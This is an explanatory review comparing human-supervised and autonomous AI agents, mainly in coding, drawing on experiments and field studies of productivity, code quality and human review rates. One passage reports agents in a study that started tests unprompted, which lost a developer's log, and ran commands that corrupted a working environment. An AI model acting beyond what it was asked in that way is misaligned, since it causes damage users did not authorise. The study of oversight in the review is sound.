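# Human-supervised and fully autonomous AI workflows compared on real tasks

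## What is being compared when people speak of supervised and autonomous AI?

A person and an AI system can divide work in many ways, from the person doing the job and asking the AI for suggestions to the AI taking an instruction and delivering a finished result unsupervised. "Human-supervised" and "fully autonomous" are loose names for the two halves of that range. The choice between them became practical when companies gave large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and code, access to tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. A model that uses such tools to work through many steps is called an AI agent, and it can take actions such as issuing a refund as well as write text.

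The people who build and deploy an agent decide how much of this it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple job. The paper illustrates this by following one model, with the same tools and the same request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), through five roles for the user. These range from an operator who does all the long-term planning to an observer who can only read the logs and pull an emergency switch. If one model can work under all these arrangements, an experimenter can hold the model fixed and vary only the human part. Few studies do this cleanly, so it helps to specify what each one varied.

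### One refund, four configurations

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that an $80 jacket arrived torn and asks for the money back.

In the **copilot configuration**, a clerk handles the request. The AI may summarise the complaint, find the returns policy and draft a reply, but the clerk must approve any payment. If the AI misreads the policy, its bad suggestion has no effect unless the clerk accepts it.

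In the **approval-gated configuration**, the AI reads the message, looks up the order, checks the policy and fills in the refund, then waits for a clerk's approval. A mistake takes effect only if the clerk approves it, but the clerk is judging work the AI did, perhaps for the two-hundredth time that day. Feng and colleagues worry that approval may become "meaningless rubber stamping" and that an agent may not reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need it.

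Under **exception supervision**, the AI issues the refund without prior approval while a supervisor watches live conversations, or receives an alert when the sum exceeds, say, $200 or the customer demands a human. Handing a case from the AI to a person is called escalation. Mistakes take effect unless somebody notices them in time, and an $80 refund to the wrong account would not trigger an alert.

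In the **fully autonomous configuration**, the AI handles the request from message to payment with no human input or review. People may audit the records later and find errors, but too late to prevent them.

| Configuration | Who issues the refund | Who can stop it | When an error takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The clerk | The clerk, by not acting | When the clerk acts on a bad suggestion |
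| Approval-gated | The AI, after consent | The clerk, by refusing | When the clerk approves it |
| Exception supervision | The AI | A supervisor who notices in time | At once, unless someone steps in |
| Fully autonomous | The AI | Nobody, short of switching the system off | At once |

A shop can often get back money it refunded by mistake, but other errors are harder to undo. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the tasks people brought to Anthropic's chatbot Claude by how reversible they were, who outside would see the result and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the conversations with a task to grade, 12% fell in the top tier, where the work is irreversible or has major public, financial or legal consequences. A check made after an error has taken effect is much less useful for such work.

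### "Autonomous" work that a person still reviews

Much of what researchers and vendors call autonomous belongs in the second row of the table, because a person still decides whether the agent's work takes effect. A coding agent given a bug to fix, for example, edits files and runs tests with nobody watching. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project that someone normally reviews before merging. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) describes such agents as autonomous contributors and names the pull request as one of the features that distinguish them from assistants inside a code editor. The paper also cites an earlier count in which project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

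This is unattended execution followed by human review, which makes it an approval-gated configuration with a single late checkpoint. A checkpoint is any point at which a person can approve, correct or stop the AI's work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise sort coding tools by how the code gets written, into autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. People still work on the later steps between code and released product, and Demirer and colleagues find that these human bottlenecks weaken the gains. In describing its top level of autonomy, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

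A workflow labelled as supervised can also be autonomous in practice. For example, a shop may employ a "human overseer" who reads a weekly sample of refunds, days after they all went out. The AI still issues each refund with full autonomy. It is therefore more useful to sort studies by when a human checks the work (before each step, before the result takes effect, while the AI is acting, or afterwards) than by the tool's label.

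### The Human Agency Scale

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and the levels of driving automation (SAE J3016) are the best-known descendant. Most such scales count upward in machine independence. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, turned the ruler around and counted upward in human involvement. They built their Human Agency Scale for a survey in which 1,500 US workers rated how much collaboration with an AI their own tasks would need. The original labels run from H1 to H5. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, renamed them:

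- A1, full automation: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- A2, minimal human input: the agent needs a person only at a few key points.
- A3, equal partnership: the two work back and forth.
- A4, agent-assisted: the person leads and contributes substantially.
- A5, human-driven: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The scale began as a way to describe tasks, but experimenters can also set the level themselves. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task at different levels, with a language model playing the human.

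The scale only partly matches the four configurations. A1 is the fully autonomous configuration, A2 resembles an approval gate, and copilots sit at A4 and A5. Exception supervision has no level of its own, since a supervisor may contribute nothing to a thousand refunds and then take over the next one completely. The scale measures how much the person contributes, but not whether the contribution comes before or after an error takes effect. The original wording of the middle level also defines H3 as a partnership "outperforming either alone", which assumes a result that has to be tested by experiment.

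When Shao, Zhao and colleagues applied this scale to 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, they classed 72% as led by the human and 18.2% as H1 or H2, the automated end. Tasks such as making slide decks dominated that end. But even when the AI makes a deck alone in a chat window, a person receives it and decides whether to show it to anyone. The sample also excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for agentic work. It is good evidence of how people use a chatbot but of limited use for judging the balance between supervised and unattended agents.

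### Three comparisons that people confuse

If the shop reports that clerks with AI close 30% more requests than clerks without it, it is comparing AI with no AI. The gain may justify buying the software, but it doesn't show whether the clerk should draft, approve, watch or leave the work to the AI, because any of these could still be best.

A second comparison sets the person plus AI against the AI alone, to test whether the person adds anything. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two terms that distinguish this question from the first. If H is the score of the human alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the two together, there is **augmentation** when T is greater than H, and **synergy** when T is greater than both H and A.

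In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The humans alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the humans with the AI's advice 69%. The AI augmented the humans by 14 points, so without an AI-only arm the study would have looked like a clear success. But there was no synergy, because the team scored four points lower than the AI alone. In another experiment with the same design, people classified images of birds. The humans alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%, a synergy of nine points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it, which is a plausible hypothesis.

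Augmentation in this sense is a measured result, but on the Human Agency Scale the word covers any arrangement from A3 to A5, whether or not it improved anything.

Few studies can detect synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI compared with working without it, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, can show whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI. On average, the pooled estimates show augmentation without synergy.

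The third comparison holds the model fixed and changes the amount of autonomy. The shop might run one agent with approval on every refund, then with approval only above $200, then with none. This is the comparison a manager needs, but it is hard to find one in which only autonomy changes. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, came fairly close. They had 20 regular users of the GitHub Copilot assistant work on the same type of programming task with Copilot and with an agent, OpenHands. Participants could choose among several models in Copilot's chat panel, while OpenHands ran only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues judged the models similarly proficient, but the two products still differ in more than how often the person has to act, so a gap between them cannot be attributed to autonomy alone.

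Only the second and third comparisons bear directly on the choice between supervised and autonomous work. Results of the first kind are background.

### What counts as better

Even a well-controlled comparison can favor supervised AI on one measure and autonomous AI on another. Studies measure elapsed time (from request to finished result), human working time, the quality of the result, its cost in wages and computing, and, less often, rare severe errors. Researchers can calculate throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time, from either elapsed time or human working time. Chen and colleagues, for instance, measured effort as the time the user spent, which leaves out time when only the agent was working.

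A workflow can do better on quality and worse on cost. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared an agent with a chatbot at writing statistical code. The agent's work was of higher quality, but its runs cost 3.4 times as much. It removed nearly all the loud failures, where the script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of the silent ones, where the script runs and returns a wrong number. The remaining failures were mostly silent ones, which a tired reviewer would miss.

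An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A shop has 100 refund requests. A clerk with a copilot needs six minutes for each request and makes one mistake in total. An unattended agent needs 15 minutes for each, because it queries slow systems and retries, and makes three mistakes in total. A clerk then spends an hour on the complaints. Wages are $30 an hour and an ordinary mistake costs $50.

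| Per 100 requests | Copilot | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Elapsed time per request | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wages | $300 | $30 |
| Computing | $5 | $20 |
| Ordinary mistakes | $50 | $150 |
| Total | $355 | $200 |

The agent cuts human working time by 90%, but each request takes longer and the total cost of mistakes triples. However, if the agent can work on all 100 requests at once, it finishes the batch in 15 minutes, while the clerk takes ten hours.

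The agent has the lower total cost. But suppose that once in every 1,000 requests it pays $2,000 to a fraudster whom the clerk would have recognised. This adds an average of $200 per hundred requests, which raises the agent's cost to $400 and makes the copilot cheaper. A trial of 100 requests, however, has about a 90% chance of containing no such case (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). In about nine out of ten such trials, the agent would therefore appear cheaper, and the shop would discover the fraud losses only after removing the clerk.

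## Do developers get more done by delegating to a coding agent than by working with an assistant?

Developers generally get more done by delegating when the tasks are short and self-contained. In three controlled experiments, developers who gave a job to a coding agent spent less time on it than developers who used an AI assistant and did more of the work themselves. The results differ on whether delegating also produced correct code more often. There is also evidence that developers who delegate know less about their own code afterwards.

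Chen and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot with the OpenHands agent in April and May 2025. The 20 participants were students who had used Copilot but never a coding agent. Three-quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task: collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing program, or fixing a bug in one.

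Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, compared two modes of the same product, Copilot Ask and Copilot Agent. Their 24 developers had a brownfield task, meaning they had to get to know existing software. Ask mode is for questions, and Microsoft's *Ask Mode vs Agent Mode* (2025) likens it to consulting an experienced developer. In Agent mode, according to GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes*, the developer makes a high-level request, and Copilot determines which files to change and proposes edits and commands. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the developer still had to accept the edits.

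In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small browser game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that only helped with syntax.

These experiments compare a copilot with a closely supervised agent. In all of them, a person was there to look at the agent's results and ask for changes.

### Working time and waiting time

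Chen and colleagues found that, among participants who solved their task, Copilot took up an average of 25.1 minutes of the user's time and OpenHands 12.5. The Copilot figure covers the whole session, but the OpenHands figure covers only the periods between the agent stopping and starting again, when the user was reading its output or writing the next instruction. With the agent's working time included, OpenHands took an average of 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than Copilot.

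The developer therefore gains about 15 minutes only if they have other work to do while the agent runs. The participants had none, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". In a company, the gain would depend on how well people switch between several tasks, which the experiment did not test.

Those averages also cover different sets of tasks, since they leave out everyone who failed. Nobody solved either web-data problem with Copilot, so those problems count only towards the agent's average. This probably makes Copilot look better than it should, because its average omits its hardest cases.

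Appelt and Glauben found a larger saving, with mean completion time falling by 61.7% in Agent mode. If that figure covers the task from start to finish, the agent saved elapsed time as well as effort, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Neither study's figure is a good forecast for another team, because the samples were small (20 and 24 people) and codebases and tasks vary a great deal.

The developers rated their workload 57.4% lower on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Chen and colleagues' participants also reported less mental effort with the agent. But such ratings can mislead. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared 20 developers reading code with and without AI help, using both questionnaires and reaction times, which are a more objective sign of mental load. As its title indicates, work that feels easier can take more mental effort. The study did not compare levels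 of autonomy, but it is a reason to read the 57.4% as a measure of how the work felt.

The recordings of Chen and colleagues' participants show that the agent saved effort after the first draft of the code was written. With both tools, people typically pasted the task description into the chat and let the AI write most of the code. Copilot users then had to install the right software packages, run the code themselves and copy error messages back into the chat, and one spent about eight minutes getting the setup right. OpenHands did most of this itself. Much of the benefit of delegation thus came from the agent's ability to run and test code, rather than from a better first draft.

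### Did the code work?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. If the tools were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

Chen and colleagues deliberately picked problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone in earlier evaluations. If OpenHands would still have failed them alone, its 60% success rate depended on the people steering it, which would suggest synergy. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not run the agent alone on the same tasks under the same conditions, and they had rewritten some of the problems.

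Appelt and Glauben found a large time saving but no significant improvement in correctness. An experiment with 24 developers can easily miss a moderate improvement, so this result doesn't show that the two modes produce equally good code. The results may differ from those of Chen and colleagues because Chen and colleagues set problems that many people could not finish in 40 minutes with Copilot. On a task that nearly everyone can finish, an agent can save time but can't raise the success rate much.

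### Did only the autonomy change?

The comparison of Copilot's two modes comes closest to isolating autonomy, because both modes are part of the same product. But users can choose the language model in Copilot's chat panel, and Appelt and Glauben's abstract does not name the model or state whether it was the same in both modes. If developers in Agent mode had a stronger model, some of the 61.7% is due to the model. Even with identical models, the modes differ in what the AI can do as well as in how often it waits for a person. An agent that can edit files and run tests gets feedback that an assistant answering questions does not.

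The problem is more obvious in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where both the product and the model could differ. Copilot's chat panel also had an agent mode, so the two conditions may have overlapped. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, though they still published results unwelcome to the company, including the participants' preference for Copilot.

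Balepur and colleagues ran both tools on GPT-4.1 and randomly assigned students to one or the other. Their chatbot, however, was much less helpful than a commercial copilot. It could not see the student's files, and it was instructed to refuse any request to write the project's code and to give at most a few lines of generic example code. Agent users finished building the game faster and met more of its requirements, but this exaggerates what a developer would gain by switching from an ordinary assistant. The experiment is better suited to studying how people's understanding of a program changes when they stop writing it themselves.

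In a well-known trial by the research organisation METR, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They used the agent interactively rather than autonomously, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, so the trial provides little evidence about delegation.

### Understanding code that someone else wrote

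After the students finished their game, Balepur and colleagues asked them 12 questions about the code they had just submitted. A language model tailored the questions to each student's program, and while answering, the students could see only the snippets of code included in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
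| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users' scores on the snippet questions were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could barely recognise their own programs. That matters little if they can open the file and look. Not knowing what a part is for is more serious, because a reviewer who doesn't know this would struggle to judge whether an agent's next edit is safe. However, both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, which reviewers also need to do.

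The students then had 20 minutes to add new features to their game, this time all with the restricted chatbot. Few had expected this. Agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference well within the range of chance. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to split the difference into parts:

- Agent users started from a more complete game, which was worth about +18 points.
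- They understood it less well, which cost about 20 points.
- Everything else came to about +6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On this account, the agent gave its users a better starting point but left them less able to build on it, and the two effects cancelled out. The overall result is solid in that the agent was assigned at random. The split into two effects is less certain because students' understanding of their code was not randomly assigned, and those who understood it well may have differed in other ways that the model does not capture.

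Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully tended to show better understanding. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes by simply sending another prompt. But the careful reviewers also started with stronger programming skills, and their average was still below the chatbot group's, which was about 84%.

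The students knew they understood less when they used the agent, since their ratings of their own understanding tracked their test scores. They still preferred it to the chatbot, although many wanted to be able to switch between the two. Student projects may encourage this preference because nobody has to maintain the game later, whereas a professional responsible for a payment system has more reason to care about understanding how it works.

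Chen and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants how well they understood the output. They found that 55% felt they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the overall difference in Copilot's favour was just short of statistical significance. Some found the agent, OpenHands, hard to control, and one had not expected it to create ten files of more than a thousand lines each. Participants leaned towards staying with Copilot in future, even though they had solved more than twice as many tasks with the agent. They were regular Copilot users with only 40 minutes' experience of OpenHands, so habit may partly explain this preference.

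Assistants can also weaken developers' understanding of the code. In *Code Comprehension with GitHub Copilot*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) report that Copilot improved performance on programming tasks in existing codebases, but with trade-offs in comprehension. Developers seem to lose some understanding once an AI writes part of the code, and more when they delegate to an agent.

### Handing over the whole job or one step at a time

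In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects. Nearly all the developers had contributed to the project they worked on. An attempt counted as a success if the developer was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it as a pull request, in some cases after further tests or setup. The developers dropped four issues for unrelated reasons and succeeded on 16 of the other 29 (55%).

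Developers who pasted in the whole issue and asked the agent to solve it succeeded 38% of the time. Those who split the issue into parts, gave the agent one part at a time and checked each result before going on succeeded 83% of the time, though they used more prompts (an average of 11 per issue, against 7). When an attempt to solve the whole issue at once failed, the developer had to understand a large change they had not designed before they could repair it.

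The percentages fit the overall 55% only if developers worked step by step on about 11 or 12 of the 29 issues, but elsewhere the paper attributes 18 of the 33 to the step-by-step developers. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though the gap may well be real.

A bigger problem is that the developers chose their own strategy. One said they would trust the agent with a contained issue but guide it through one that touched several parts of the codebase. If everyone did this, the one-shot group would have had easier issues, and the true advantage of working in steps would be even larger. But the opposite bias is equally plausible, because developers need to know the code well to split an issue into sensible parts, and those who know it well are more likely to fix the issue by any method. Developers who had recently contributed more to a project gave the agent more expert advice, and developers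 succeeded on 64% of the issues where they gave such advice, compared with 29% of the rest.

The type of issue also mattered. Developers fixed all five bugs that only concerned the user interface but only five of 13 other bugs, so a few easy issues in one group could shift its success rate considerably. To separate the effect of the strategy from the effects of the developer and the issue, an experimenter would have to randomly assign developers to delegate everything or work in steps. Kumar and colleagues make no causal claim and warn against generalising from so small a sample.

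Their observations still help show what "supervision" involved. Developers watched the agent live during 84% of their prompts and inspected the edits after about two-thirds of the responses that changed code. Most people could not give several agents nearly that much attention at once. Appelt and Glauben saw the developers in their study move from active collaboration to passive supervision in Agent mode. If that is typical, some of the time saved may come from checking less, and a short experiment would count it as a gain with no downside.

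### Faults that appear after the session

All three experiments ended within hours of the code being written, and the students' extension task was the closest any of them came to testing maintenance. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to change, or contain a security hole that nobody notices for months. To detect such problems, researchers would have to follow the code after developers merged it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code in repositories for 90 days and found that projects reverted changes by the agent Codex at half the human rate and changes by the agent Devin at 1.3 times that rate. But people may give agents easier work than they give colleagues, so such data cannot replace an experiment.

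Rare, expensive mistakes, like the fraudulent refund in the shop example, are even harder to detect in samples this small. Kumar and colleagues did see smaller accidents. One developer lost a test log while reading it because the agent started new tests unprompted, and another abandoned an issue after a long series of the agent's commands corrupted the working environment. A terminal command takes effect at once, unlike an edit that waits for approval, so even a developer who was watching could be too late to stop it.

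The studies also used old models, all released by April 2025. Chen and colleagues' agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Kumar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better agents should fail less often on whole issues, which might narrow the gap between one-shot and step-by-step work. It is less clear that they would help developers understand the code, because developers have even less reason to read code that usually works.

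Two newer laboratory studies can help explain how people supervise an agent, but neither varied how much the agent did on its own. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) gave 16 developers the same coding agent and randomly chose which of them would also see a graph of the project to help them oversee the agent. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) followed ten experienced developers as they used Copilot in a codebase of about 67,000 lines.

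## What happened to software output and quality after agents began working unattended?

Output rose, but the amount of code rose much more than the amount of finished software. People also reviewed a smaller share of the code. In open-source projects the code became more complex, while the one company that researchers followed closely did not have to undo changes more often. This evidence covers months of real work, unlike the short laboratory sessions. But developers and projects chose when to adopt agents, so the comparisons depend on how well the researchers matched adopters with others.

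### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects, by combining their public activity there with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, with interactive agents that work while the developer watches and agents that work unattended.

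The matched event study lines developers up by the week they first used a tool and tracks their output before and after. It pairs each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. The shared date matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, so a randomly chosen control would make the tool look better than it is. The one-year gap keeps out controls who were quietly using AI themselves. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel.

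The main measure is the commit, a saved bundle of related changes. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with each developer's earlier output.

| Tool | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Unattended agents | 34% | 72% | 14% | not estimated |
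| All three together | about 180% | about 150% | about 50% | about 30% |

Demirer and colleagues report that commits rose 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with unattended agents added as well. These figures are cumulative, so unattended agents contributed only about a fifth of the 180%. The 30% increase in releases excludes any contribution from unattended agents, because the researchers could not tell how much an agent's commits had contributed to a release. The interactive agents' 20% increase in releases varied by tool, with a 29% rise among Claude Code adopters and hardly any among users of Copilot's interactive agent.

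The percentages are also averages of each person's own change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Unattended agents added commits equal to 105% of previous output among the least active quarter of developers, and 7% among the most active quarter, who averaged about 20 commits a week. A company that employs full-time programmers will probably see a gain closer to 7%.

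Some of the increase could still come from people adopting tools at the start of a busy period. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular packaging tool that involves no AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

### Why ten times the code is not ten times the software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. Developers combine lines of code into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to a release. At each stage, people must check the pieces, fit them together and decide what to keep. If AI speeds up only the writing, reviewers have more code to check in the same number of hours. Some of the gain is lost at review, and more at every later stage.

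How much is lost depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. At high values, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human effort applied to it, which is close to fixed proportions.

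With their estimates, if the code arriving at a stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in code initially raises the stage's output by about 0.75%. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

Suppose a team writes and reviews 20 changes a week, and an agent then doubles the writing to 40. The formula gives a multiple of 1.43, so about 29 changes get through review. If the agent writes 200 changes, about 32 get through, and that number stays about the same even if the agent writes unlimited code, because the first term in the formula shrinks to nothing and only the reviewers' fixed effort remains. But if the team doubles its review effort along with the code, all 40 changes get through.

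Later stages reduce the gain again:

| Code written | After one human stage | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 10 times as much | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Unlimited | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.20 |

The numbers are less precise than they look. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. They fitted its two parameters to the autocomplete results alone and assumed that every stage works the same way. When they applied it to interactive agents, it predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than developers made, probably because agents also help with the later stages. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, since a team that publishes once a month can put twice as many features into each release without changing the count.

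The broad explanation is still convincing. It implies that a team whose reviewers are already fully occupied will gain little from a better agent that writes more code, but could gain a lot from one that makes review quicker or makes some of it unnecessary.

### More apps, no more use

Demirer and colleagues then looked at software released to the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. A long decline on Google Play partly reversed, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

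Total use of new apps did not grow. In all three large stores, the combined ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no more time and attention to give. The data don't distinguish between these explanations or identify which apps agents wrote. But they rule out the most optimistic reading of the commit figures, that 180% more coding activity would soon give people much more software they want.

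### Projects that already had AI editors gained little

Agarwal and colleagues studied whole projects, which is a stricter test of output because a project's total does not rise when an agent makes commits that people would otherwise have made.

The researchers took open-source projects with at least ten agent pull requests and treated the date of the first one as the date of adoption. They then split the projects by whether configuration files showed earlier use of an AI code editor such as Cursor. To find controls, they used each project's age and recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt an agent in a given month, then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language. This left 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent, with 606 controls, and 117 projects that had used an AI editor first, with 73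 controls.

| Change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Automated code warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The complexity score estimates how hard the code's logic is for a person to follow.

The right-hand column is closer to the choice between supervised and unattended work, since those projects already had AI help before they added agents. They got little extra output, and by the sixth month their commits were about 35% below the level expected without an agent. The sample is small, so given the standard error on the 3% estimate, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 14% to a gain of about 23%.

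Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already made the easy gains, and that the work of sorting and merging contributions then limited what agents could add. The projects with AI editors were also busier, with a median of 740 pull requests against 122 in the other group, so review may have held them back more. If so, the difference between the columns partly reflects project size rather than earlier use of AI.

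The rise in complexity is less certain than it looks in the table. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so an agent cannot have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues found several isolated differences like this in complexity and warnings. They call these concerning but do not think they amount to a sustained earlier trend. Some of the 43% rise may therefore come from projects that were already growing more complex when they adopted agents. Complexity rose in both groups, so the direction is believable, but the exact size is doubtful.

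### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can tell its staff to keep up with pull requests that open-source volunteers could ignore for weeks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat it as close to a best case.

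The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come simply from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces.

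It is less certain how much of this AI caused. The main estimate in He et al., which compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, was a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that builds up with use. The gain was also concentrated in newer repositories. In those created before 2022, it was only 12% and not statistically significant, which fits the weak results in established open-source projects.

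Most of the AI work came through Cursor and Claude Code, and the records do not show whether a developer was watching while the agent ran. The company's experience therefore provides little evidence about unattended coding, but much more about the checkpoint at the end.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Review is the bottleneck in Demirer and colleagues' model, and the company responded by automating much of it. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. In roughly half of all cases, a person approved the change without comment and may or may not have read it carefully, or at all.

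Changes that got a substantive human review still took longer in 2026 than before the surge. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company as a whole sped up again because fewer changes got such a review.

### How complexity can rise while reverts stay flat

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, although more bad code should have got through if people were checking less. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes by the same developer were more common in the two weeks after an AI-written change than after other changes. New features were more common too, by nearly the same margin, so those developers were busier in general.

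He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat as well, although their figures show it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that did not merge therefore rose from 9% to 15%, which adds noticeably to the discarded work when volume has tripled.

These results can be consistent with the rise in complexity that Agarwal and colleagues found, because reverts and complexity measure different kinds of fault. Suppose an agent adds a new discount to a shop's checkout by inserting a fourth special case into a function that already has three. The discount works and the tests pass, so nobody reverts the change. But the function is now more complex, and the next person to edit it may need an hour to understand it instead of ten minutes.

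The two studies also looked at different code. A company with paid staff and automated reviewers may get cleaner work from its agents than an open-source project does. He and colleagues did not measure complexity, so it could have risen in the code they studied too. They found that bug-fix pull requests grew faster than feature pull requests, 2.6 times compared with 2.1, but could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

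Reverts also miss any fault that nobody has noticed yet, such as a hidden security hole. The flat revert rate is good evidence that the code did not suddenly start breaking, but only weak evidence that two-thirds human review is as safe as nine-tenths.

### How much agent work does nobody else review?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has the broadest count of human review, covering 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It counts a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI were reviewed throughout the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, which implies that somewhat more than a quarter of them had no formal human review.

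The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it. Among those the audit calls fleet operators, apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%. It fell only to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. The same group had a rate of about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these developers were already skipping formal review fairly often, and the rate fell further when agents arrived.

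Other open-source data show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect the reverse if reviewers were focusing on the riskiest changes.

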